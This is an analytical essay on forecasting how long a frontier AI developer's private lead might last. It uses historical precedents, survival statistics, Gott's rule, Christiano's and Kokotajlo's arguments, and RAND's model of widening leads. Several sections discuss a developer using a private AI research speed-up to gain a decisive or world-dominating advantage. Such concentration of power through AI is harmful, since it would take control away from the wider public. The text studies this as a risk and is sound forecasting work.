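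Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* that if some durations are longer than the longest observation window, the data can reveal the relative frequency of the shorter ones but not what share of all cases they make up. The missing share could in theory be almost anything. A forecaster can fit an exponential curve and extend it past the window, but a good fit to the observed durations is no evidence that the extension is right, because the missing secrets might be a separate group that lasts much longer.

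Ablon and Bogart avoided most of this problem by starting from the holder's own list, which included secrets that had not come out. Some truncation remained. BUSBY held back an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. The analysis also excluded 13 "immortal" flaws, in software that is no longer maintained, because survival analysis normally assumes that every case will eventually end. Leaving out these flaws shortens the average lifetime.

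### What eleven cases can support

We can calculate a rough interval for the median without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Each case is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, like a coin toss. The interval from the third-shortest case to the third-longest misses the true median only if at least nine of the eleven cases fall on the same side of it. The chance of that is 134/2,048, or about 6.5%, so the interval has roughly 93% confidence.

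The data are compatible with a typical advantage of anywhere from 0.4 to 16 years. If Ultra would have lasted longer than 16 years, the upper end rises to as much as 34 years.

The probability that an advantage lasts more than a year is also uncertain. Eight of the eleven cases lasted that long, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 94%. That would be enough to reject a forecast that gives a similar advantage a 5% chance of lasting a year, but not to choose between 50% and 90%.

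Both intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the eleven cases are independent random draws from one population, but these are cases that historians happened to record and that suited this kind of comparison. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the intervals without removing the selection bias.

Differences between the classes are even harder to establish. Ablon and Bogart had 127 cases and found no statistically significant difference in how long exploits lasted by type of flaw, operating system, type of source code or method of attack. Three of the five classes here have only one case each.

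The two leads in AI models are a partial exception, since they are the shortest of the eleven. If class made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 55. This suggests that leads between frontier developers are shorter than the historical ones, but the evidence is weaker than 1 in 55 implies because the two cases are hardly independent. OpenAI caught up in both, and the two matches came less than five months apart.

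### Is secret leverage short-lived?

Some of the evidence that AI leads are short comes from models that outsiders could test, so it can't show how quickly a rival would match a model it had never seen. This weakens a common reason for not worrying about insider advantages, which is that secret leverage never lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a version of that argument about national leads in AI. It cites comparisons of publicly testable models in Stanford's AI Index, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

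Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how fast secrets get out. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, his formula for the chance of exposure within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million. He concluded that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable.

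His numbers don't support that conclusion for an AI developer. If 1,000 employees know a secret, the chance of exposure within five years is 2% at his lowest rate and 66% at his highest. His sample also includes no secrets that were kept, since all three came out. Grimes accepts that this could make his estimate of *p* too high, though he thinks his other, deliberately cautious assumptions more than make up for it. His formula also gives the chance of exposure, not of a match.

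In three of the eleven cases, rivals did not know what the holder could do or how. The advantage lasted more than 5.3 years for Ultra, 16 years for differential cryptanalysis and about 120 years for the Chamberlen forceps. In the other eight cases, rivals knew about the capability while the holder still had the advantage, and the median advantage lasted 2.2 years. The BUSBY exploits were also secret, and half of them lasted more than five years.

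The claim is therefore wrong as a general rule. Its defenders could fairly reply that we remember the Chamberlens and IBM's cipher designers because their secrets lasted, and that three cases can't show that long secrets are typical. But the record also omits secrets that nobody has revealed, which probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, and no one can measure which effect is larger. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that other leading developers have matched released frontier models within weeks or months. It is only weak evidence about a model that a developer never announces.

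Even good data can seem to support either side, depending on the period chosen. Outsiders found about 40% of BUSBY's flaws over the full 14 years, but only 5.7% in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. In a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon warned that such figures are easy to manipulate. Anyone who predicts that a secret will soon get out should therefore specify a time period.

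## When a causal model should override the precedents

Eight of the eleven advantages in the last section lasted more than a year, but none of them involved a technology that did much of the work of inventing its successor, as AI might. A forecaster who thinks this difference matters has to decide how far to depart from the base rate, and research on forecasting gives reasons both for and against departing from it at all.

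### Why start from precedent

In 2002 the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported a study in which people forecast when they would finish their Christmas shopping. One group described where, when and how they would shop, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Students made a similar mistake with assignments, expecting to finish 10 days before the deadline but finishing one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so they knew the base rate but hadn't used it.

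A harder test comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and the 34 in 1997, 15 in total specialized in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

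The table gives average Brier scores. A Brier score is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The base-rate forecast gave every case the same probability, equal to the share of such events that went on to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
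|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation specialists clearly beat the base rate over 10 and 25 years. Their 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for the countries that did become nuclear powers and 9% for the rest, while non-specialists averaged 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. In Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts of up to five years, specialists had also struggled to beat base rates for leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

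Knowledge of a particular case can therefore improve on precedent, but expertise doesn't guarantee that it will. The samples were small, and a base rate that treats Sweden and North Korea alike is fairly easy to beat. The proliferation specialists could also reason from particular causes in particular countries. One set of forecasts from 1997 came with the explanation that nationalism in South Asia would outweigh international sanctions, while Israel and the United States would obstruct any bomb programme in the Middle East.

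### Objections to the outside view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people apply the experimental results on the outside view far too widely. Participants who did well with it were forecasting something they had done many times, so the new case was the same kind as the old ones. He proposes that in other situations, if the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. He points out that engineers plotted the first flight to the Moon from physics, with no earlier Moon flights to average.

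Yudkowsky's rule is useful, but a forecaster can satisfy it just by making the class more varied. Chlorine gas, forceps and a spinning machine have so little in common that almost anything would fit in a class with them. The members also need to be similar enough that their durations help predict the next one. Frontier models released since 2023 meet both requirements fairly well as precedents for the next released model, but less well for a model that a developer never releases and uses to speed up its own research.

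In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) objected to how people use the term. He listed eight things he had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing a claim because it sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the other methods benefit from a reputation that reference classes earned. One model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He recommended dropping both terms and naming the method. Someone who compares an AI lead with the nuclear monopoly would then have to call the comparison an analogy, since it uses only one case.

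One reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that you avoid a word for a while to work out what you meant by it, not to ban it. Another commenter kept both terms because they seemed to mark a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his stronger advice and thought the disagreement was mainly about what happens in practice. The milder version seems enough for forecasting insider advantages, as long as forecasters publish their cases in a form readers can check, such as a table of eleven durations, rather than just stating that monopolies never last.

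Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, expects AI to progress much as other technologies have. In a passage that Katja Grace quotes, he says he never saw a choice of architecture, the overall design of an AI system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting lots of details right mattered far more. If he is right, a single secret is unlikely to put one developer far ahead. But his view of architecture is also a causal claim, so he and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI works as well as about how to forecast it. Hanson's time as an AI researcher also ended long before modern language models. He has separately compared AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, but two past cases can't support much, and a commenter on *Taboo “Outside View”* felt that calling this comparison an outside view overstates its strength.

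### Christiano's argument that AI leads will not last

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed an argument to Grace's online discussion of *Superintelligence*. He was answering the idea that one small group could use AI to dominate the world. His argument has five steps:

1. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition.
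2. A small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size.
3. The group will usually sell or lease the technology anyway, because a technology is more useful the more widely people can use it. In a war this could help an enemy, but allies still share with one another until only a few factions are left.
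4. Larger groups therefore overtake smaller ones.
5. Anyone who expects AI to turn out differently has to show why AI is an unusual technology.

Bostrom's main reason was a sudden jump in productivity. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. He added in the comments that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output. Ten thousand times $1 billion is $10 trillion, about a tenth of the roughly $100 trillion the world now produces each year.

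A commenter objected that the team could succeed with far less if it overpowered armies or stole what others produced. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that a government would more likely seize a rich company's assets than the company would seize the government's. He took more seriously the chance that AI research might suddenly become much more valuable than other resources. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then hold 90%. But he thought the change would have to surprise everyone else, because otherwise they would invest in AI research too.

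These thresholds are much too high for an insider AI advantage. The leader only has to stay ahead of its best single rival, rather than outproduce the world, because competing developers don't pool their research. A modest difference in speed could be enough. Step 3 is also weaker for a model that helps with AI research, because the developer can run thousands of copies itself and benefit without selling any. Step 1, like the record of general-purpose technologies, is biased because people remember the technologies that spread.

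Step 5 still seems right. If similar advantages have usually ended quickly, a forecaster who expects a long one should be able to explain what will be different.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo tried to give such an explanation in 2019 without assuming a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's own prediction that the AI transition would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he claimed that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. If so, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough at the speed Christiano predicted.

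Kokotajlo thought a company could keep such a lead because leaks, spying and the pressure to make money would not speed up nearly as much as research. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit, and its parent company was covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to dominate the world.

He later decided that the argument had a serious mistake. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in time. Let *G* be the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks, and let *v* be the number of ideas the rival gains each month. Then

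lead in months = *G*/*v*.

If the leader is 120 ideas ahead and its rival gains 10 a month, the lead is 12 months. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the rival gains 100 a month and covers the same gap in 1.2 months. The leader's staff can still do the same things that outsiders can't, but for only a tenth as long.

The mistake matters most if the leader produces only a small part of the progress it benefits from. In Kokotajlo's example, the leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public work that its rivals can also read. A general acceleration then helps everyone almost equally, and the leader's secrets keep it ahead for less and less time.

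The calculation assumes that the stock of secrets stays the same size, so it may underestimate the lead. If every secret leaks after a year and both developers start finding new secrets ten times as fast, the gap can grow from 120 ideas to 1,200 over the next year. That would bring the lead back to 12 months. When a reader made a similar point, Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader but wasn't sure they would help enough.

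### When only the leader speeds up

If the leader has an AI system that speeds up research and its rival doesn't, the lead grows instead of shrinking. Count progress in months of work at the rival's normal pace. A leader that starts *a* months ahead and works at *s* times that pace for *t* months ends up ahead by

*a* + (*s* − 1)*t*.

A leader that starts three months ahead and works at four times the rival's pace for six months finishes 21 months ahead. The table compares this with other ways a fourfold speed-up could arrive. The last column shows how long the rival, at its pace by then, would take to reach the leader's position.

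| Who speeds up fourfold | Gap after six months, in months of normal work | Lead in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Both, on the same day | 3 | 0.75 |
| Each, on reaching the same level of AI | 12 | 3 |
| The leader only | 21 | 21 |
| The leader, then the rival six months later | 21 | 5.25 |

Kokotajlo compares the third case to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

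In the last case, the lead grows only because the leader had the faster system to itself for six months, longer than its original three-month lead. If the rival had matched the system after two months, the gap would have been nine months of normal work. The rival would need 2.25 months to close it at four times the normal pace, so the lead would have shrunk from three months to 2.25. In general, when both sides work at the faster pace afterwards, the lead grows only if *t* is greater than *a*.

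The private period *t* ends when the rival gets an equivalent system, so it is the length of an insider AI advantage. The precedents therefore still matter to a forecaster who expects AI to transform research. If rivals keep matching each other's models within weeks, as they have with released ones, the insider won't have long to benefit from a private speed-up.

### How large and how private the speed-up might be

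*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025), who found that improvements in AI software have recently been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months. Automating AI research might make this progress three to six times faster. That range applies to a future in which AI has taken over the research, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps developers today.

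The share of the gain that one developer would keep is even less certain. Sytsma assumes that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after ideas had spread and followers had imitated the leader. He chose that fraction for simplicity. Even if a developer published excellent figures on how much AI speeds up its staff, they would not settle this question, because its rivals may get just as much help from their own models.

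The record of released models is some evidence that no developer has yet had a large private speed-up. A developer that had worked at four times its rival's pace for six months would have gained 18 months on it, or about 21 points on Epoch AI's index at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Google and OpenAI overtook each other within weeks in late 2025 and early 2026, by about a point or less each time. AI was either not speeding up their research much or speeding it up by similar amounts at both companies.

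The same evidence can't rule out a speed-up whose results stay inside a company. If developers keep models capable of AI research to themselves, the index could show two companies as level when one is far ahead.

### RAND's model of leads that close or widen

Sytsma models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, once AI can do any work a person can. The model follows the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the first two gaps change like this:

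change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × use gap

A negative λ means that the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14 a year, for example, a gap halves in about five years. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. When both λs are negative, the gaps close if

λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

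In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the λs is 0.0625, which exceeds the product of β and ρ, 0.005, so the gaps close. In another, both λs are −0.2, but β and ρ are 0.9. The products are then 0.04 and 0.81, so the gaps widen, although each would shrink if it didn't feed the other. A hardware shortage holds the leader back at first, but it can later protect the lead if the leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware than the follower can afford.

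Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap eventually closed in only 20% to 24% of the runs, and that share was almost the same for every head start. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

Those percentages depend heavily on the values Sytsma allowed for λ₁. In his model, a positive λ₁ means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, which widens the lead. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and most of the divergence therefore comes from the chosen range. Where λ₁ was negative, the gaps closed in more than half of the runs. Sytsma presents the results as a description of how leads could behave, not as a forecast.

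The model can't be used to estimate how long one company's lead over another will last, because it compares whole economies over 20 years and assumes that followers don't try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma accepts that if followers did try harder, many of the runaway leads would level off at a very large but finite size. But the condition for a widening lead is useful, because it shifts the focus from how large the lead is today to whether being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead. It also suggests that a developer that keeps its best model internal gives up some of the feedback that might have kept it ahead, because it learns less from customers' use and earns less to spend on chips.

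### Leaks, theft and hoarding

Leaks limit the lead a developer can gain from a private speed-up. Suppose a rival always knows everything the leader knew *k* months ago and needs *b* months to put it into practice. The lead can't be longer than *k* + *b* months, however fast the leader works. If AI research leaked within about a year, as Mansfield found for industrial inventions, and a rival needed four months to use what it learned, the lead would be at most about 16 months, rather than the 21 months in the table.

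The limit depends on the assumption that everything leaks, and tacit know-how may not. Ord's guess that key AI ideas take two months to two years to leak is also a wide range. Still, a long lead is more exposed than a short one. Little may leak in three months, but hundreds of employees would have to keep a two-year lead secret.

Staff who move to a rival take ideas and judgment about which experiments to try, but not the trained model, so the rival still has to do the training. If outsiders can't use the model, rivals can't distill it, which would mainly hold back open-weight developers.

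Theft of the trained model would have the largest effect. A rival that stole a model capable of AI research, and had the chips to run it, would immediately gain the leader's current capability and its speed-up in AI research. In Grace's discussion, one commenter asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was worse. Those delays are probably short compared with the years the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb from stolen designs.

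A developer that keeps its work to itself can still use what others publish, unless they stop publishing too. Kokotajlo expected several leading companies to "go quiet" at about the same time, and imagined a one-year lead falling to six months through spying, sales and leaks.

Leaks and rivals' own research seem likely to keep most leads between well-funded developers below about a year and a half, even with a private speed-up. This is a judgment based on Mansfield's figures and a guess at building time, and a developer with unusually good security could hold a longer lead.

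### A test for adjustments

A forecaster should move away from a base rate only for a difference that passes four tests:

- **Mechanism.** The forecaster can name what will make the new advantage last longer or end sooner. "AI is unprecedented" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't identify a cause.
- **Direction.** The mechanism has to push the duration one way. A general acceleration of research sounds like a reason to expect a longer lead, but by itself it shortens the lead in calendar time.
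- **Size.** The forecaster can estimate the effect in months, even roughly. Otherwise the honest response is to widen the range without moving its centre.
- **Observable sign.** Something outsiders can see would count for or against the mechanism, ideally before the advantage ends.

The difference also has to be between this case and the precedents behind the forecast. An AI model is easier to steal than a battleship, so it makes sense to shorten a forecast based on weapons, but not one based on earlier AI models, because those were just as easy to steal.

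| Proposed difference | Direction and size | Observable sign | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader can use AI to speed up research | Longer, by *s* − 1 months of normal work for each month it stays private | Its new models pull further ahead of rivals' at each release | Yes, weighted by its probability |
| All developers speed up together | Shorter, roughly in proportion to the speed-up | Several developers release large improvements more often | Yes, if the leader's stock of secrets doesn't grow as fast |
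| Nobody outside can distill the model | Longer, mainly compared with open-weight developers, by an unknown amount | The developer keeps the model internal | Widen the range upwards |
| A thief could copy the trained model | Shorter than for weapons | A confirmed theft | Only for forecasts that start from weapons |
| AI is a revolutionary technology | Unclear | None | No |

An adjustment for something that may not happen should change the probabilities and not simply add months. Suppose the closest precedents suggest a three-month lead, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the leader will have a private speed-up that extends it to 15 months. The most likely duration is still three months. The average rises to

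0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4 months,

and the chance that the lead lasts more than a year goes from almost nothing to about 20%. Someone who reported only the average would hide both possibilities.

The forecaster should also write down what evidence would change the 20% estimate. The estimate should fall if the two leading developers match each other's next few models within weeks and neither appears to be withholding a much better one. It should rise if one of them stops releasing its best models while its published research results keep improving faster than its rivals'.

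## Weighing the precedents and stating a forecast

Once a forecaster has a base rate for each class of precedent, the largest remaining choice is how much weight to give each class. Typical durations range from a few months for AI models to 15 years for Arkwright's spinning machine, so changing the weights can easily move the forecast by years.

### Scoring similarity

In psychological experiments, people who read a new story tend to recall earlier ones with similar surface details, although they trust a comparison more when the two stories share a causal structure. A model that breaks into computers brings Ultra to mind because both involve secrets and spies. Chlorine gas may be the better precedent, even though it looks nothing like a language model, because the enemy already had the industry to make it.

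A forecaster can guard against surface likeness by writing down, before looking at any durations, which features should affect how long an advantage lasts. The earlier cases suggest five:

- **Who holds it.** A company's staff can resign and join a competitor, whereas a state can prosecute people who talk.
- **Whether using it reveals it.** Rivals could capture a tank, but they could not see a deciphered message.
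- **The cost of copying it.** A rival that already owns the chips or factories can start at once.
- **The number of close rivals.** The second country put a person in space within a month, and the third took 42 years.
- **Renewal.** A developer that already has a better model loses less by releasing the old one.

The table applies these features to a frontier model that a developer has announced but not released. "Varies" counts as a failure to match.

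| Feature of the announced model | AI models | Weapons and codes | Industrial products | Arkwright's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds it, and staff can leave | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders know about it but cannot examine it | No | Varies | No | Yes |
| Rivals already have most of what they need to copy it | Yes | Varies | Varies | No |
| At least one rival is close behind | Yes | Yes | Varies | No |
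| The holder will replace it within months | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Matches** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI record lacks the second feature because developers were selling most of those models, so rivals could query them. The Arkwright precedent lacks the first because the 15 years were Britain's lead over other countries, not his firm's lead over British competitors.

No formula turns these scores into weights. One simple rule is to halve a class's weight for each feature that doesn't match. The AI record then gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/16, or about 73% and 9% after scaling the weights to add up to 100%. Dividing by three for each mismatch instead gives the AI record 90% and the others about 3% each. The size of the penalty matters as much as the scores, so a forecaster should try more than one penalty.

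### Does a structured comparison help?

Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a formal version of this process in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, which makes it harder for experts to disregard their comparisons and forecast what they already believed.

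The experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided, they were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though they may simply have known more about the subject. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

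Giving extra weight to confident experts wouldn't have helped either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a study of unaided forecasts in which 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and 35 low-confidence ones were 41% accurate. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the usual assumption that more confident forecasts are more accurate.

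A later test found a smaller benefit from analogies. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet safety training for parents. One question was how many weeks would pass before half the eligible students had taken up the subsidy. Experts who used analogies were 8.4% more accurate on average than those who did not, and the improvement was larger for those who recalled more cases or closer ones. Most could recall only one or two. In this version the experts made the final forecast themselves, which may have weakened the method.

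Discussion helped in this study, contrary to Green and Armstrong's result. Experts who revised their forecasts after seeing anonymous feedback from others improved their accuracy by 27%, and a group that met in person improved by 54.4%. But the 54.4% figure comes from one group of five people who met in a restaurant and had listed and rated analogies before they talked.

Nikolopoulos and colleagues also asked for ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The unaided experts' ranges contained it only 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who feels sure that an AI advantage will last between three and six months should probably widen that range.

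### The 2025 workshop

A 2025 workshop gave AI forecasters data from several reference classes at once. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes how six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their estimates assumed that somebody in the United States would develop such a system by the end of 2035.

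The organisers had sorted 35 American innovations into five classes and calculated how often the government had led the work:

| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Technologies with civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Megaprojects | 78% |

Participants could set their own weights in an interactive tool. With equal weights, it gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. A plain average of the five shares is 52%. The 7-point difference comes from the method of combining the cases. The tool used a regression to estimate the effect of belonging to each class and then applied those effects to AI.

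The participants' final average was 34%, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. A forecaster could reach the same 34% by giving past AI developments 70% of the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other classes. The participants didn't report weights, so they may have reasoned differently.

Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the reference classes. The organisers still concluded that the workshop had changed few minds, partly because initial forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in final ones. That statistic doesn't show on its own that forecasts moved little, because if everyone had raised their forecast by exactly ten points, the initial forecasts would have explained all of the variation. But the organisers also report that most changes were small, and the average interval stayed about 50 points wide.

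Nobody knows the outcome yet, so we can't tell whether the data improved the workshop's forecasts. The workshop does suggest that showing people base rates isn't enough to make them agree. Asking people to weight the precedents before they see the rates would at least show whether they disagree about which precedents are relevant or about something else.

### Combining the classes

The weights can be read as probabilities that the new advantage will behave like each class. If class *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and survival function *S*ᵢ(*t*), the combined forecast is a *mixture*:

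S(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*t*).

For illustration, suppose each class follows an exponential distribution, so that *S*ᵢ(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/median).

| Class | Median | Source of the median | Chance of lasting over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 4 months | Dated periods of internal use before the public had an equivalent | 12.5% |
| Weapons and codes | 35 months | Bostrom's six races pooled with the six other cases | 79% |
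| Industrial products | 41 months | Average time to competitors' entry, 1967 to 1986 | 82% |
| General-purpose technologies | 180 months | Arkwright's machine | 95% |

The 4-month figure is a rounded middle value of the periods given earlier for GPT-4, o3 and Mythos Preview. The periods do not all end at the same kind of event, because the weapons and Arkwright figures stop when a rival matches the capability, which may be before the public can use it. A few months of internal use by the rival would barely change a median of 35 months.

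With equal weights, the chance that an advantage lasts more than a year is 67%. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, close to those from the halving rule, it is

0.7 × 0.125 + 0.1 × (0.79 + 0.82 + 0.95) ≈ 34%.

Nothing about the history has changed between the two calculations.

Averaging the durations would lose most of this information. With the second set of weights, the weighted average of the medians is about 28 months, and an exponential curve with that median gives a 75% chance that the advantage lasts a year. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, recommends mixtures for combining forecasts, but its example contains a similar mistake. It combines one forecast of 3 to 4 years and another of 1.5 to 2 years into a forecast of 2 to 3 years with wider uncertainty. A mixture would have two peaks, and most of the range from 2 to 3 years would be in the gap between them.

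The mean of a mixture can also be misleading. Here the median is about six and a half months but the mean is 41 months, because a few advantages last for decades. Reporting the probabilities that an advantage lasts at least 6, 12 and 24 months is better.

### Updating as the advantage persists

If the advantage is still running after *t* months, each class's weight changes to

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*S*ᵢ(*t*) / S(*t*).

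Based on the AI class, the advantage had only a 35% chance of surviving six months, compared with between 89% and 98% based on the other three. Surviving six months is therefore evidence for the slower classes.

| Class | Weight at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 70% | 47% | 25% |
| Weapons and codes | 10% | 17% | 23% |
| Industrial products | 10% | 17% | 24% |
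| General-purpose technologies | 10% | 19% | 28% |

At the start, the advantage had a 34% chance of lasting 12 months. After six months, it has a 51% chance of lasting *another* 12 months. The chance rises because surviving six months shows that this case probably isn't one of the short ones, not because the advantage has become stronger with age. Within each class, the chance of ending in the next month stays constant.

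The update is valid only if the forecaster would have noticed the advantage ending. Six months without news that a rival has matched the model is much weaker evidence if a rival could have done so in secret. The forecaster must also choose the model before knowing how long its advantage has lasted. A forecaster who picks the one advantage out of twenty that survived a year, then treats its survival as a surprise, will overstate the evidence for a long lead.

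### If none of the precedents fit

The mixture so far assumes that AI will behave like one of the listed classes. It might not, so some weight should go to "none of these". That part of the forecast still needs a distribution, which could come from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long something will last from its age alone.

Suppose somebody comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. The remaining time is more than *k* times the past if that moment falls within the first 1/(1 + *k*) of the total, so

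P(future > *k* × past) = 1/(1 + *k*).

Under Gott's (1993) rule, something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Gott illustrated the rule with the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. The rule gave a 50% chance that the wall would last about another 2.7 to 24 years, and it fell after 20. If we know only that an AI advantage is six months old, the rule gives a one-in-three chance that it lasts at least another year, and a 95% chance that it lasts between another five days and almost 20 years.

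The rule assumes that the observer arrives at no special time and has no other information about how long such things last. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. People usually start forecasting when a developer announces a model, which is likely to be early in the advantage. Forecasters also know roughly how often developers release models and how quickly rivals have caught up.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, made a more basic objection. If you know that something is under way but not how old it is, the rule is correct and nearly useless. Once you learn its age *t*, you should take your earlier beliefs about its total duration, rule out everything shorter than *t*, and rescale what remains:

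P(future > *k* × *t*) = S((1 + *k*)*t*)/S(*t*).

The mixture updates exactly this way. The expression equals 1/(1 + *k*) at every age only if S(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, meaning that no length of time is more typical than any other.

In 1999 Caves found six pet dogs over ten years old and offered Gott $1,000 bets, at 2:1 odds in Gott's favor, that each would die before reaching twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long. Gott said "I don't do bets" and argued that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from Caves's full list of 24. By 2008 all six dogs had died, as anyone who knows how long dogs normally live could have predicted.

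Gott's own test doesn't answer the objection. *Space Longevity* reports that the 95% range was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on May 27, 1993, with one case undecided. But the sample included leaders regardless of how long they had served, and Caves agrees that the rule works in that situation.

Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a narrower version of Gott's rule. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been shooting for ten minutes and one that has been shooting for years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second one stop. The philosopher Elliott Sober had earlier objected to using the rule to predict how long species last, because he expected most biologists to say that someone without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that data may be hard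 to get, and that Gott himself lets data override the rule.

Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, argued that some versions of Gott's rule conflict with the standard method of updating probabilities, but Monton later changed his mind and added a note in 2005 that Gott was mostly right when no other information exists. Critics and defenders therefore largely agree about what to do in practice. Gott's rule is a reasonable model for the part of the forecast that assumes the precedents are irrelevant, but it shouldn't replace the precedents.

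The rule needs an age, so it gives no answer on the first day. One solution is to use the median *m* from the precedents in place of the age:

*S*₀(*t*) = *m*/(*m* + *t*).

Once the advantage has lasted much longer than *m*, this gives almost the same predictions as Gott's rule. Novelty should widen the forecast, making both very short and very long advantages more likely. An exponential distribution gives a 6.7% chance that the advantage ends within a tenth of its median and a 0.1% chance that it lasts more than ten times its median, while *S*₀ gives 9.1% for both.

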